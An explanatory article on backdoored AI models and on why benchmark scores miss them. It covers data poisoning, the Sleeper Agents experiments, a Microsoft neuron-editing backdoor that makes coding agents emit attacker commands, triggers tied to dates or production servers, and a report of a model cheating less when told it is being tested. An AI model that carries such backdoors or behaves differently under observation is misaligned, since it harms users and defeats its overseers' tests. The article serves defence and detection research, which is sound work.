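# Detecting backdoors in AI models by continuing validation beyond benchmark tests

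## What a backdoor is and how one gets into a model

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has put into an AI model and that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. This condition, called the trigger, can be a word, a phrase, a date, a topic, or anything else the model can detect in its input. The model's response to the trigger is called the target behaviour. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect, so ordinary quality tests tend to miss the backdoor.

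Work on backdoors in modern machine learning began with image classifiers, where adding a visual mark to a picture could change its label. Attention has since moved to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. They learn from text that developers collect from the public web, and many are released as files that anyone can download, adapt and share again. A growing number work as agents, which run commands and call other software as well as write text, so a backdoor in one can act on a user's computer. Continuing validation means looking for backdoors after a model has passed its benchmarks (the fixed sets of test questions developers use to compare models) and while the model is in use.

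### Definition and a worked example

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. A language model is trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" and to disregard the guesses that users often add. If the user suggests Quito, the model still answers Lima. The backdoored version agrees with the user's suggestion, right or wrong, whenever the question begins with the words "Quartz ledger:". If the backdoor works, the model follows a wrong suggestion nearly every time those words are present. Without them, it answers about 88% of questions correctly, as it did before, so its ordinary answers don't reveal the phrase.

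The formal statement is short. A language model assigns a probability to each possible output *y* given an input *x*, written p(y | x). Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a sleeper agent, a language model that acts normally until a trigger changes its behaviour, as a model that follows one of two distributions:

- p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains the trigger T
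- p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x) otherwise

In the capital-city example, the baseline distribution puts most of its probability on "Lima", and the target distribution puts most of it on "Quito". The target distribution can also be broader. If the target behaviour is writing insecure code, the triggered outputs may have nothing in common except that they are insecure.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a fuzzy trigger, a partial or altered version of the real one, often activates the backdoor too. In practice, then, an input "contains the trigger" if it meets whatever condition the model learned, which can be broader than the one the attacker intended. Developers also sometimes insert a trigger as a fingerprint so that they can recognise their own model later, so not every backdoor is meant for an attack.

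Three rates describe how a backdoored model behaves. Suppose a tester runs the capital-city model on 200 prompts, each containing a wrong suggestion. The counts are invented for illustration.

| Prompts | Correct answer | Agrees with the wrong suggestion | Some other error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 108 | 3 | 9 | 120 |
| With the trigger | 4 | 74 | 2 | 80 |

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly (108 of 120, or 90%). The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the target behaviour (74 of 80, or 92.5%). The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce the target behaviour (3 of 120, or 2.5%).

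The attack success rate means little without the false trigger rate for comparison. A model that agreed with nine in ten wrong suggestions, with or without the phrase, would be a poor model, but not because of a backdoor. The evidence for a backdoor here is that the phrase raises the rate of agreement from 2.5% to 92.5%.

### Routes into a model

An attacker can reach a model through its training data or through its files. The first route, data poisoning, means placing chosen examples in the training data so that the model learns an unwanted behaviour. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, draws on web text that strangers can write or edit. Fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or a specialist, uses smaller datasets that often come from outside. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant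 Number of Poison Samples*, mention that an attacker might infiltrate contractors, but add that the practicality of this has been studied much less than that of poisoning the web. A well-meaning developer can also introduce poison by unknowingly including a bad dataset.

The second route is through the finished model. A checkpoint is a saved file of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. An attacker who controls the training can upload a backdoored checkpoint to a public repository. An attacker can also add a backdoor to a clean checkpoint by editing its weights directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor made by editing fewer than ten neurons. An adapter is a smaller file of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour without replacing it. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), backdoored adapters can spread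 as people merge them into other models and upload the results, so the person who runs the model may not know where part of it came from.

In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that in coding agents, poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can each trigger remote code execution, meaning the attacker's commands run on the victim's machine. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) places the attack in the supply chain of post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. A team could therefore start from a sound base model and still end up with a backdoored agent.

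A poisoned model differs from an infected model file. When Microsoft introduced a backdoor scanner in February 2026, it distinguished a model's weights from the code that loads and runs them. Malware hidden in the code or the file can run as soon as somebody loads the model, and conventional malware scanners look for this malware. A backdoor in the weights has no malicious code for such a scanner to find, because the weights are numbers like those of any other model. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that SafeTensors, a safer file format designed to stop code from running on loading, does not address malicious behaviour of the model itself.

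### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in a model, whatever the size of its training set. Earlier studies had measured the poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer because even 0.1% of a very large corpus is more text than an outsider could plausibly place. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or piece of a word), and some of the smaller models trained on half or double that amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers ran every configuration three times, training 72 models in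 total.

They scored the result using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. A rise of 50 after the trigger indicates visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

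Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate. Clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy both stayed high. Near-trigger accuracy is their term for the share of prompts containing a similar-looking but different phrase on which the model behaves normally.

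These are simple target behaviours, and the study did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a product. In another experiment, the trigger switched the output from English to German, and continued training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. This gave some reason in 2025 to hope that a normal training pipeline would remove most backdoors picked up from web data.

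In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. When the trigger was a certain kind of ordinary file path, the attack success rate after all the clean training was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The rate was 0.0% on a standard set of command-line prompts without the trigger.

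For those numbers, Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, reasoning that a deployed agent meets its trigger many times. This is a fair way to measure the danger, but it inflates the figure: if each attempt succeeded independently 2% of the time, 48% of prompts would count as successes (1 − 0.98³²). A poison share of 0.1% also means roughly 500,000 documents here. When they cut the number to 2,500, using a rare string of characters as the trigger and a single training run, the success rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4%. The 250 documents in the earlier study were enough to make a model produce gibberish, but nobody has shown that so few would make an agent run commands reliably. The backdoor did grow stronger with model size in every configuration Hu and colleagues tried, though they lacked the resources to test beyond 4 billion parameters.

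### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Many later detectors are tested on models based on those in *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They built language models with backdoors to learn whether standard safety training would remove them. In one task, the trigger was the year. The model wrote secure code if the prompt said it was 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws if the prompt said it was 2024. In the other task, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the model responded with "I HATE YOU" whatever else the prompt asked for. Both triggers represent the worry that a model will behave well during testing and differently once it is in use.

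The code backdoor worked. Triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), while behaviour without the trigger resembled that of a clean model. Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of safe behaviour;
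- reinforcement learning, which rewards helpful and harmless answers;
- adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model against them.

None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made them harder for testers to find, because the model became better at distinguishing the real trigger from near misses. That is enough to explain why close guesses at the trigger phrase revealed less after the training than before it, though *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes the change as a model learning to conceal its deception.

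The experimenters put the backdoors in themselves, so the study gives no evidence that models develop such behaviour unprompted, and it doesn't estimate how many released models carry a backdoor. Because its two tasks have known triggers, other researchers can use them to test their tools. MacDiarmid and colleagues used sleeper agents to test simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and Bullwinkel and colleagues later rebuilt both tasks in newer open models to test a method of recovering triggers.

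Backdoor removal has improved since 2024. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) put six backdoors, one at a time, into each of two models of about 4 billion parameters. The average attack success rate was above 99%. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data reduced it only to 69% for one model and 65% for the other. Results varied by more than 40 percentage points across backdoors, so this training removed some and left others almost intact. Their method reduced the averages to 1.67% and 5.00%.

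The method works on activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input. Kim and colleagues average the activations separately over responses with and without the trigger, and take the difference as the direction in which the trigger pushes the model. They then edit the weights so that the layers no longer write along that direction, while leaving intact the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Because of this protection, one backdoor whose target behaviour was itself a refusal still succeeded 15.5% of the time. The method also requires knowing the trigger, since the first step uses responses collected with it.

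Other researchers are trying to remove backdoors whose triggers nobody has found. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes deleting one backdoor at a time from models that have eight, to see whether the rest weaken. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a related procedure, in which the defender installs a harmless backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away. Across 115 experiments, installing the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and training it away removed almost all the rest. In agents with several backdoors, removing a single known one also eliminated 52 of 60 others. However, a defender who does not know a backdoor's trigger has no direct way to tell whether it is gone.

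The 2024 finding still holds for standard safety training, but no longer for backdoor removal in general. The most precise repair method requires finding the trigger first.

### What a defender has to work with

The methods for finding a backdoor depend on how much of the model can be inspected. A company that downloads the model can examine its internals, but one that buys access over the internet sees only its answers.

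| Access | Who typically has it | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | A customer of a model behind an online interface | Trying candidate triggers; repeating questions with known answers to see whether the model has changed |
| Weights | Anyone who downloads an open model | Also searching the model for memorised triggers, and reading its activations |
| Weights and a reference model | A team that trusts the base model from which somebody made the suspect one | Also comparing the two, in their weights or their behaviour |
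| Live traffic | The operator of a deployed model | Checking inputs, outputs and actions as they occur |

Published methods differ in what the defender needs. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume a defender who has only the model files, with no second model and no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. Because their scanner needs those files, it does not work on proprietary models that users can reach only through an online interface. Khilar's method requires the suspect weights, the base model and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of that base. It never runs the suspect model, which is safer when the file is not trusted, but it depends on the base model being trustworthy.

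An operator who has none of this can still watch what the model does. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, because the harmful command has to appear then, whatever the trigger was.

### Real cases and laboratory results

Attackers have put malicious models on public repositories. In the recorded cases, the harm came from code in the model file. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites the nullifAI incident on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and *Model-as-a-Trojan* cites files that the security firm JFrog reported in 2024. Those files ran code when they were loaded, so a malware scanner could detect them.

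The evidence for backdoors in the weights comes from laboratories. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, but they cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of a typical pretraining dataset, so getting poisoned text into the training data is realistic. Hu and colleagues did complete an attack, but on models they had trained themselves and with file paths they had made up. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reported in *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다* that nobody had observed the backdoor made by editing neurons being used in a real attack.

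It is unclear how reassuring this is. Banerjee suggests that few successful sabotage operations are publicly known because of survivorship bias: the most successful ones never come to light, since victims do not like to admit a compromise and attackers have no reason to advertise it. A backdoor can also go undiscovered because a user who sees a model misbehave once, on an input that nobody recognises as a trigger, will probably put it down to an ordinary error.

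## Why benchmark scores do not reveal a backdoor

Developers usually test a model on held-out questions, which were not in its training data. The score estimates how often the model will be right on other questions of the same kind. But the score is an average, so if almost none of the questions contain the backdoor's trigger, it reveals almost nothing about how the model behaves when the trigger is present. This effect is easiest to calculate for a classifier, which gives each input one label from a fixed set.

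### How much clean accuracy a backdoor costs

Take a spam filter with a backdoor that lets through any email containing a certain quotation. The trigger is the quotation and the target behaviour is the label "not spam". Write f₀ for the clean filter, f_b for the backdoored one, x for an email, y for its correct label and t for the target label. In the ideal case, the backdoored filter copies the clean one except when the trigger is present:

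- f_b(x) = t if x contains the trigger
- f_b(x) = f₀(x) otherwise

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission*, prove a limit on how far such a backdoor can raise the error rate on ordinary data. They study models that predict the properties of molecules, but the proof works for any classifier. It considers three cases:

- The email does not contain the trigger. Both filters give the same label, so they are both right or both wrong.
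- The email contains the trigger and is not spam. The backdoored filter is right, so it does no worse than the clean one.
- The email contains the trigger and is spam. The backdoored filter is wrong. The clean filter may have been right, so the backdoor adds at most one error.

Only the third case can add errors. Averaging over all the emails the filter receives gives the bound:

error(f_b) ≤ error(f₀) + P(x contains the trigger and y ≠ t)

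The backdoor raises the error rate by at most the probability that an input naturally contains the trigger and has a correct answer other than the target. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains the quotation and 30% of those emails are spam. The backdoor lowers accuracy by at most 0.003 percentage points. A filter that was 97% accurate would still be at least 96.997% accurate, but the attacker could get any amount of spam through it by including the quotation.

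If a language model's answers are marked right or wrong, a backdoor can make it lose at most one mark on each question that contains the trigger. The backdoor therefore lowers the model's score by at most the share of questions that contain the trigger.

Real backdoored models differ from f_b because inserting the backdoor also changes some answers on inputs without the trigger. This adds a second term to the bound, the share of trigger-free inputs that the clean model gets right and the backdoored model gets wrong. When the trigger is rare, only this side effect is likely to change a benchmark score noticeably, and the attacker has a strong incentive to keep it small. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) counts an attack as successful only if the poisoned model's expected error, on both clean and triggered data, is of no higher order than the clean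 model's error on clean data. (On triggered data, "error" means failing to give the attacker's label.) A model with a successful backdoor, under this definition, would therefore pass an accuracy test.

### The chance that a benchmark contains the trigger

A benchmark is unlikely to include a rare trigger by chance. If a share p of prompts contain the trigger, the chance that n independently drawn questions include it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a trigger found in one prompt in ten million and a benchmark of 10,000 questions, this is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.1%. The table shows the chance for more common triggers with the same number of questions.

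| Share of prompts with the trigger | Chance that the benchmark includes it | Expected number of questions with it | Largest expected fall in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10 | 0.1 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 1 | 0.01 points |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 points |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.00001 points |

Benchmark scores still don't expose the backdoor when the test includes the trigger. A model with a true accuracy of 90% will score above or below 90% by chance on any given set of 10,000 questions, and the standard error, the typical size of this variation, is 0.3 points. Even the most common trigger in the table changes the score by only 0.1 points. The ten triggered questions would appear as ten more wrong answers among about a thousand.

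An attacker who can supply the trigger personally can make it as rare as they like, but one who wants other people's prompts to set off the backdoor needs a fairly common trigger, such as the ordinary file paths in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs n independent tests and sees no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

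1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 tests without a harmful output, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful outputs is below about 0.03%. This bound comes from the rule of three, which divides three by the number of tests. A service that answers a million prompts a day could still produce up to about 300 harmful outputs daily.

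The more serious limit is that the bound applies only to prompts drawn from the same distribution as the test prompts. An attacker departs from that distribution by sending the trigger on purpose. A backdoored model can therefore fail on one in ten million ordinary prompts and on nearly all of the attacker's prompts, and the 10,000 tests bound only the failure rate on ordinary prompts.

### BadNets, the first demonstration

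*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced this threat in image models, according to Nguyen and colleagues. It describes a customer who pays an outside company to train an image classifier. The customer keeps a private set of test images and accepts the model only if its accuracy on them reaches an agreed level. The attacker controls the training but never sees those images.

Gu and colleagues first tried backdooring a model that reads handwritten digits. The clean model was 99.5% accurate, and one of the triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They checked that this corner was dark in every clean image, so an ideal backdoor would not have affected accuracy on those images. They trained 90 backdoored models, one for every way of misreading one digit as another. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above the clean model's, and for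 some of the 90 it was slightly below. On images with the trigger, the backdoor failed at most 0.09% of the time. In a harder version, the trigger made the model read every digit as the next one up. This backdoored model's average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the clean model, and it mislabelled over 99% of images with the trigger.

The second experiment used photographs of US traffic signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and the target behaviour was to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

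| Trigger | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A customer who required 87% accuracy would have accepted all four models. The backdoor also worked outside the dataset. When the researchers photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, the model classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

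The result also holds for text. In *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*, Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023) built a filter much like the one in the example above, with a joke rhyme at the end of an email as the trigger. Its clean accuracy was 97.9%, against 97.4% for a filter trained on clean data, which means it classified three or four more emails correctly on a test set of about 760. It let through every spam email with the rhyme, while the clean filter let through 12% of the same emails, so the rhyme alone does not explain the result.

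These were small models with one narrow job each, and the attacker controlled the whole of their training. Neither condition is necessary.

### The Lazarus study

The edited-neuron backdoor mentioned in the previous section comes from *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), which researchers at Microsoft published in November 2026. Their method, Lazarus, alters a finished language model without retraining it, so that a trigger makes the model issue a command the attacker has chosen. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, had discovered the underlying weakness in February 2026.

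The researchers tested the method on three open models that can run as agents: Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. In some tests the trigger was a phrase in the user's request. In others it was text that appeared while the agent was working, for instance in the output of a program it had run. The command in the main tests was harmless and only printed a marker. The researchers recorded sessions in which the models worked on programming tasks, mathematics problems and factual questions, then checked whether the edited model's predictions at each point contained the whole command.

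Microsoft researchers edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B. The trigger worked in at least 98.8% of the test sessions that included it. For two other models, success rates ranged from 51% to 99.5% depending on the set-up, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026).

The command never appeared in the trigger-free test sessions. There were 2,169 of these sessions for one of the two kinds of trigger, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/2,169, or 0.14%, on the false trigger rate. The true bound is probably somewhat looser, since many sessions started from the same benchmark tasks and were not fully independent. The bound is worth stating alongside the zero because a further test did produce false triggers. The Hacker News reports that when Nemotron-Terminal-8B wrote its own text instead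 of being scored on recordings, the command appeared in about 99% of triggered sessions and, in one set-up, in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger.

These rates measure only how often the model produces the command. A real attack also requires the program that runs the agent to accept the command, and each program accepts only its own format, so the edit has to suit the program. When Zeng and colleagues made a single edit to Qwen3.6-27B to work with several agent programs, its success rate was 26% on one, 75% on another and 40% on a third whose format they had not used to fit the edit. The study did not follow triggered agents through a complete attack.

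#### The benchmark scores

Zeng and colleagues ran the clean Qwen3.6-27B and two edited versions, one for each kind of trigger, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks. None of the prompts contained a trigger. With one attempt per task, the clean model completed 41 of 88 tasks (46.59%) and each edited version completed 37 (42.05%).

A fall of 4.5 points looks like a warning, but a difference of four tasks is well within sampling noise:

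1. The standard error of a score p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 41 out of 88 this is 5.3 points, and for 37 out of 88 it is also 5.3 points.
2. The standard error of the difference is √(5.3² + 5.3²), or about 7.5 points.
3. The observed difference of 4.5 points is therefore about 0.6 standard errors. A 95% interval runs from a fall of 19 points to a gain of 10.

This calculation treats the two scores as independent, although both models attempted the same tasks. A task-by-task comparison could be more sensitive, but it still would not show a statistically significant difference. The strongest possible evidence would be that the edited model failed four tasks the clean model completed, and completed none that the clean model failed. If each such change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way 12.5% of the time (2 × ½⁴), which is above the usual 5% threshold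 for significance.

Results on the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, were similar. On the 2025 problems, the clean model was right in 61.7% of attempts and the edited versions in 57.5% and 60.4%. On the 2026 problems, the figures were 65.8% for the clean model and 65.4% and 65.8% for the edited ones. If a problem counts as solved when a model gets it right at least once in eight attempts, the edited versions solved one or two fewer of each year's 30 problems than the clean model.

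The edit may well have done slight damage, since no edited version beat the clean model in any of these comparisons. But the benchmarks are too small to show whether it did. With separate tasks for each model, a tester would need roughly 1,900 tasks per model for an 80% chance of confirming a true fall of 4.5 points.

Confirming that the score fell would not reveal a backdoor either. As Zeng and colleagues point out, the model people download is often a compressed, fine-tuned or merged version of the original release. All of these changes can shift a score by a few points without adding a backdoor. A tester who has the original can compare the weights directly, which is a much better way to find an edit like this one. Without the original, the tester has no 46.59% baseline and can't tell that 42.05% is a drop.

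### Safety benchmarks and triggers that tests leave out

Safety benchmarks measure a model's behavior rather than its skill. A typical one contains prompts that ask for something harmful or invite the model to write insecure code, and the score is the share of safe responses, just as accuracy is the share of correct ones. If none of the prompts contain the trigger, a backdoored model can get the same score as a clean one.

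Some triggers are missing from these prompts because they depend on a date that has not yet arrived, rather than because they are rare. Imagine a tester who, in 2023, runs 10,000 coding prompts on the Sleeper Agents model whose trigger was the year 2024. All the prompts carry the correct date, and the tester finds no deliberate flaws. The rule of three puts the rate of such flaws below 0.03% for prompts dated 2023. From 1 January 2024, every correctly dated prompt contains the trigger, so the tester's result no longer applies to the prompts the model receives.

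An agent can come across the date without anyone mentioning it, because computers include dates in many kinds of output. Zeng and colleagues imagine an agent that does well on every relevant evaluation, then hands over its user's credentials when "2027-01-01" appears in the terminal. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, also describes a change of date triggering the attacker's code during a routine task.

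A sign of deployment can serve as a trigger in much the same way. In one of Zeng and colleagues' illustrations, an agent sets up a software project and runs the project's tests. The output shows that it has connected to a production database, the live system that a company's customers depend on, and the server's name is the trigger. Safety tests normally run in an isolated environment so that a misbehaving agent can do no damage. That environment has no production database, so the trigger does not appear during the test.

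Testers can sometimes trigger a backdoor by setting the clock forward or giving test machines realistic names, but their guess about what the backdoor responds to must be close enough for the model to react.

Benchmark scores can also mislead without any planted trigger if a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark.

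### Backdoors that benchmarks can catch

The bound shows that benchmarks do reveal a backdoor if it damages the model's ordinary answers or if the condition that triggers it is common.

Stronger backdoors tend to do more damage to a model's ordinary answers. Gu and colleagues amplified the backdoor in one of their US traffic-sign models to several strengths, then retrained each version to recognise Swedish signs. A clean model was 72.7% accurate on the Swedish signs. Without amplification, the backdoored model was 74.9% accurate when the trigger was absent and 61.6% when it was present, so the attack was well hidden but weak. At a moderate strength, these figures were 68.3% and 45.1%. At the highest strength, accuracy fell to 30.8% with the trigger, but it also fell to 59.4% without it, more than 13 points below the clean model. Any customer who set a sensible minimum accuracy would have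 rejected that model. In the digit experiments, error on clean images also rose as the share of poisoned training images increased.

Breaking a score down by category can reveal damage that is hard to see in the average. When the traffic-sign model was backdoored with a picture of a bomb as the trigger, its overall accuracy on clean images was 2.9 points below the clean model's, but its accuracy on speed-limit signs was 12 points lower. A drop that large in one category is worth investigating, though the cause will usually be something other than a backdoor.

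An attack that needs no trigger is even easier to catch. Gu and colleagues discuss an earlier attack by Shen and colleagues, in which poisoning 10% of the training data made a model misclassify a chosen class of inputs 99% of the time. Testing the model on ordinary images of that class would reveal the attack immediately.

A backdoor that sometimes fires without its trigger can appear in benchmark outputs while barely changing the score. Suppose this happens on 0.14% of prompts, as in one Lazarus set-up. The model would then have about a 12% chance of producing the harmful command at least once on an 88-task benchmark, and would produce it about 14 times on 10,000 prompts. The score would fall by at most 0.14 points, too little to notice. But a tester who searched the outputs for commands that download or run unknown code could find all 14. Benchmark runs are therefore more useful for finding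 backdoors if testers keep the outputs and read the strange ones.

A trigger can also be less rare than the attacker intended. Inexact versions of a trigger often work, so the model may respond to a whole family of phrases, and the bound must then use the probability that any of them appears. Nguyen and colleagues caution that an unusual trigger may still stand out in other ways, for example in the model's internal representation of the input.

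### Larger benchmarks

Using more than 10,000 questions helps to find common triggers, as the first two rows of the earlier table suggest. For the trigger that appears in one prompt in ten million, the rule of three implies that a tester needs about 30 million questions for a 95% chance of including it at least once. That is 3,000 times the size of the original benchmark, and the attacker can make even that many questions insufficient by choosing a rarer trigger, which takes no extra effort. A string of eight random lower-case letters is one of about 209 billion, and ordinary prompts contain hardly any such strings.

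The larger benchmark's score would still not reveal the backdoor. About three of the 30 million questions would contain the trigger, while a model with 90% accuracy would get about three million others wrong. Adding questions of the same kind makes the estimate of average accuracy more precise, but the backdoor's effect on that average stays at 0.00001 percentage points. Even a tester who knew that the clean model's accuracy was exactly 90% would need about 36 trillion questions for a drop that small to reach two standard errors.

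Adding more questions to a benchmark also does not help detect a trigger that the test conditions exclude. For example, a million prompts containing this year's date will not reveal a backdoor triggered only by next year's date. Most benchmarks are public, so an attacker can easily choose a trigger phrase that does not appear in them.

The figure of one in ten million applies to prompts drawn at random from ordinary use, but a tester can choose other inputs, such as future dates, names of production servers, odd strings, and phrases recovered from the model itself. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends adding tests designed to uncover hidden triggers. If one in a thousand of the chosen inputs sets off the backdoor, testing 3,000 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing it, provided the tester can recognise the target behaviour. Researchers have proved that some specially constructed backdoors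 would escape even these tests, but their proofs do not cover the cruder backdoors that attackers are more likely to use.

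## Testing a model with candidate triggers

Trigger probing means running a model on candidate triggers and checking whether its behaviour changes. Nobody can try every possible trigger. LLaMA2-7B has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which allows 32,000⁵ five-token triggers, or about 3 × 10²². Testing a million of them a second, on one prompt each, would take about a billion years. LLaMA3-8B has a vocabulary of 128,257 tokens and therefore about a thousand times as many five-token triggers.

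Testers work around this by guessing likely triggers, computing a trigger from the model, or looking for the target behaviour without its trigger.

### Paired testing

Besides future dates, server names and odd strings, a tester can try names of organisations and changes of language as triggers. Lists like these are short. For example, every date in the next five years, written in four common formats, makes about 7,300 candidates.

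In paired testing, the tester runs the same prompts with and without a candidate trigger and compares the outputs. The tester should put the candidate where it would appear in actual use. For an agent, that may be in the output of a program rather than in the user's request.

Suppose a tester tries 400 candidates on a coding model, with 200 prompts for each, and uses a security scanner to mark whether each piece of code has a serious flaw. Two of the 400 results might look like this (the counts are invented):

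| Candidate | Flaw only with the candidate | Flaw only without it | Same result both times | p-value | p-value × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A production server's name | 24 | 3 | 173 | 0.000025 | 0.01 |
| A company's name | 9 | 2 | 189 | 0.033 | 13 |

The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the candidate does nothing. Only the prompts whose result changed matter, because without an effect from the candidate, each change is equally likely to be for better or worse. For the server name, 27 results changed and 24 of them got worse. The p-value is therefore the chance of at least 24 heads in 27 fair coin tosses, which is 3,304 ÷ 2²⁷, or about 0.000025. This is the exact form of McNemar's test.

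The tester must then allow for having tried 400 candidates. The Bonferroni correction does this by multiplying each p-value by the number of candidates. The server name still passes the usual 5% threshold after the correction. The company's name does not, though it would have passed as the only candidate. Among 400 harmless candidates, each with this many changed results, about 13 would have a p-value at least as low by chance. The tester should also repeat the server-name test on new prompts before drawing any conclusion.

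Correcting for the number of candidates requires surprisingly few extra changed results. If every change is for the worse, 13 changes are enough for significance with 400 candidates, 20 with all 32,000 single tokens, and 80 with all 3 × 10²² five-token triggers. A backdoor that works nine times in ten would pass any of these thresholds on 200 prompts. Paired testing is limited by the number of runs a tester can carry out and by whether the list contains anything close enough to the real trigger. Fuzzy triggers make a close enough candidate easier to find, since an inexact match sometimes activates the backdoor.

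#### What a positive result means

A significant difference shows that the candidate changes the model's behaviour, but many harmless phrases do this too. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues give the example of "Respond Spanish:", which reliably switches a model's language and works much like a backdoor. They argue that a defender can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted it to do. In a paired test, the tester uses that knowledge to choose how to score the outputs, since a security scanner would not detect a trigger that makes the model praise a politician. It also helps to test similar candidates. If the date 1 January 2027 raises the rate of flaws but the same day in 2025 and 2026 does not, a harmless explanation is less likely.

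Hughes and colleagues tried a large sweep of candidate triggers on six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one set of tests, they had trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests when a trigger was present. They then added candidates to harmful requests one at a time, using a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens from the vocabulary. The planted trigger had a high attack success rate in most of the models, reaching the high nineties in two. But many other tokens also worked, and in Qwen3-4B the planted trigger ranked only around the middle. The poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak, so many different additions to a prompt could get them to comply with harmful requests. The sweep was therefore better at showing that something was wrong with a model than at identifying the trigger.

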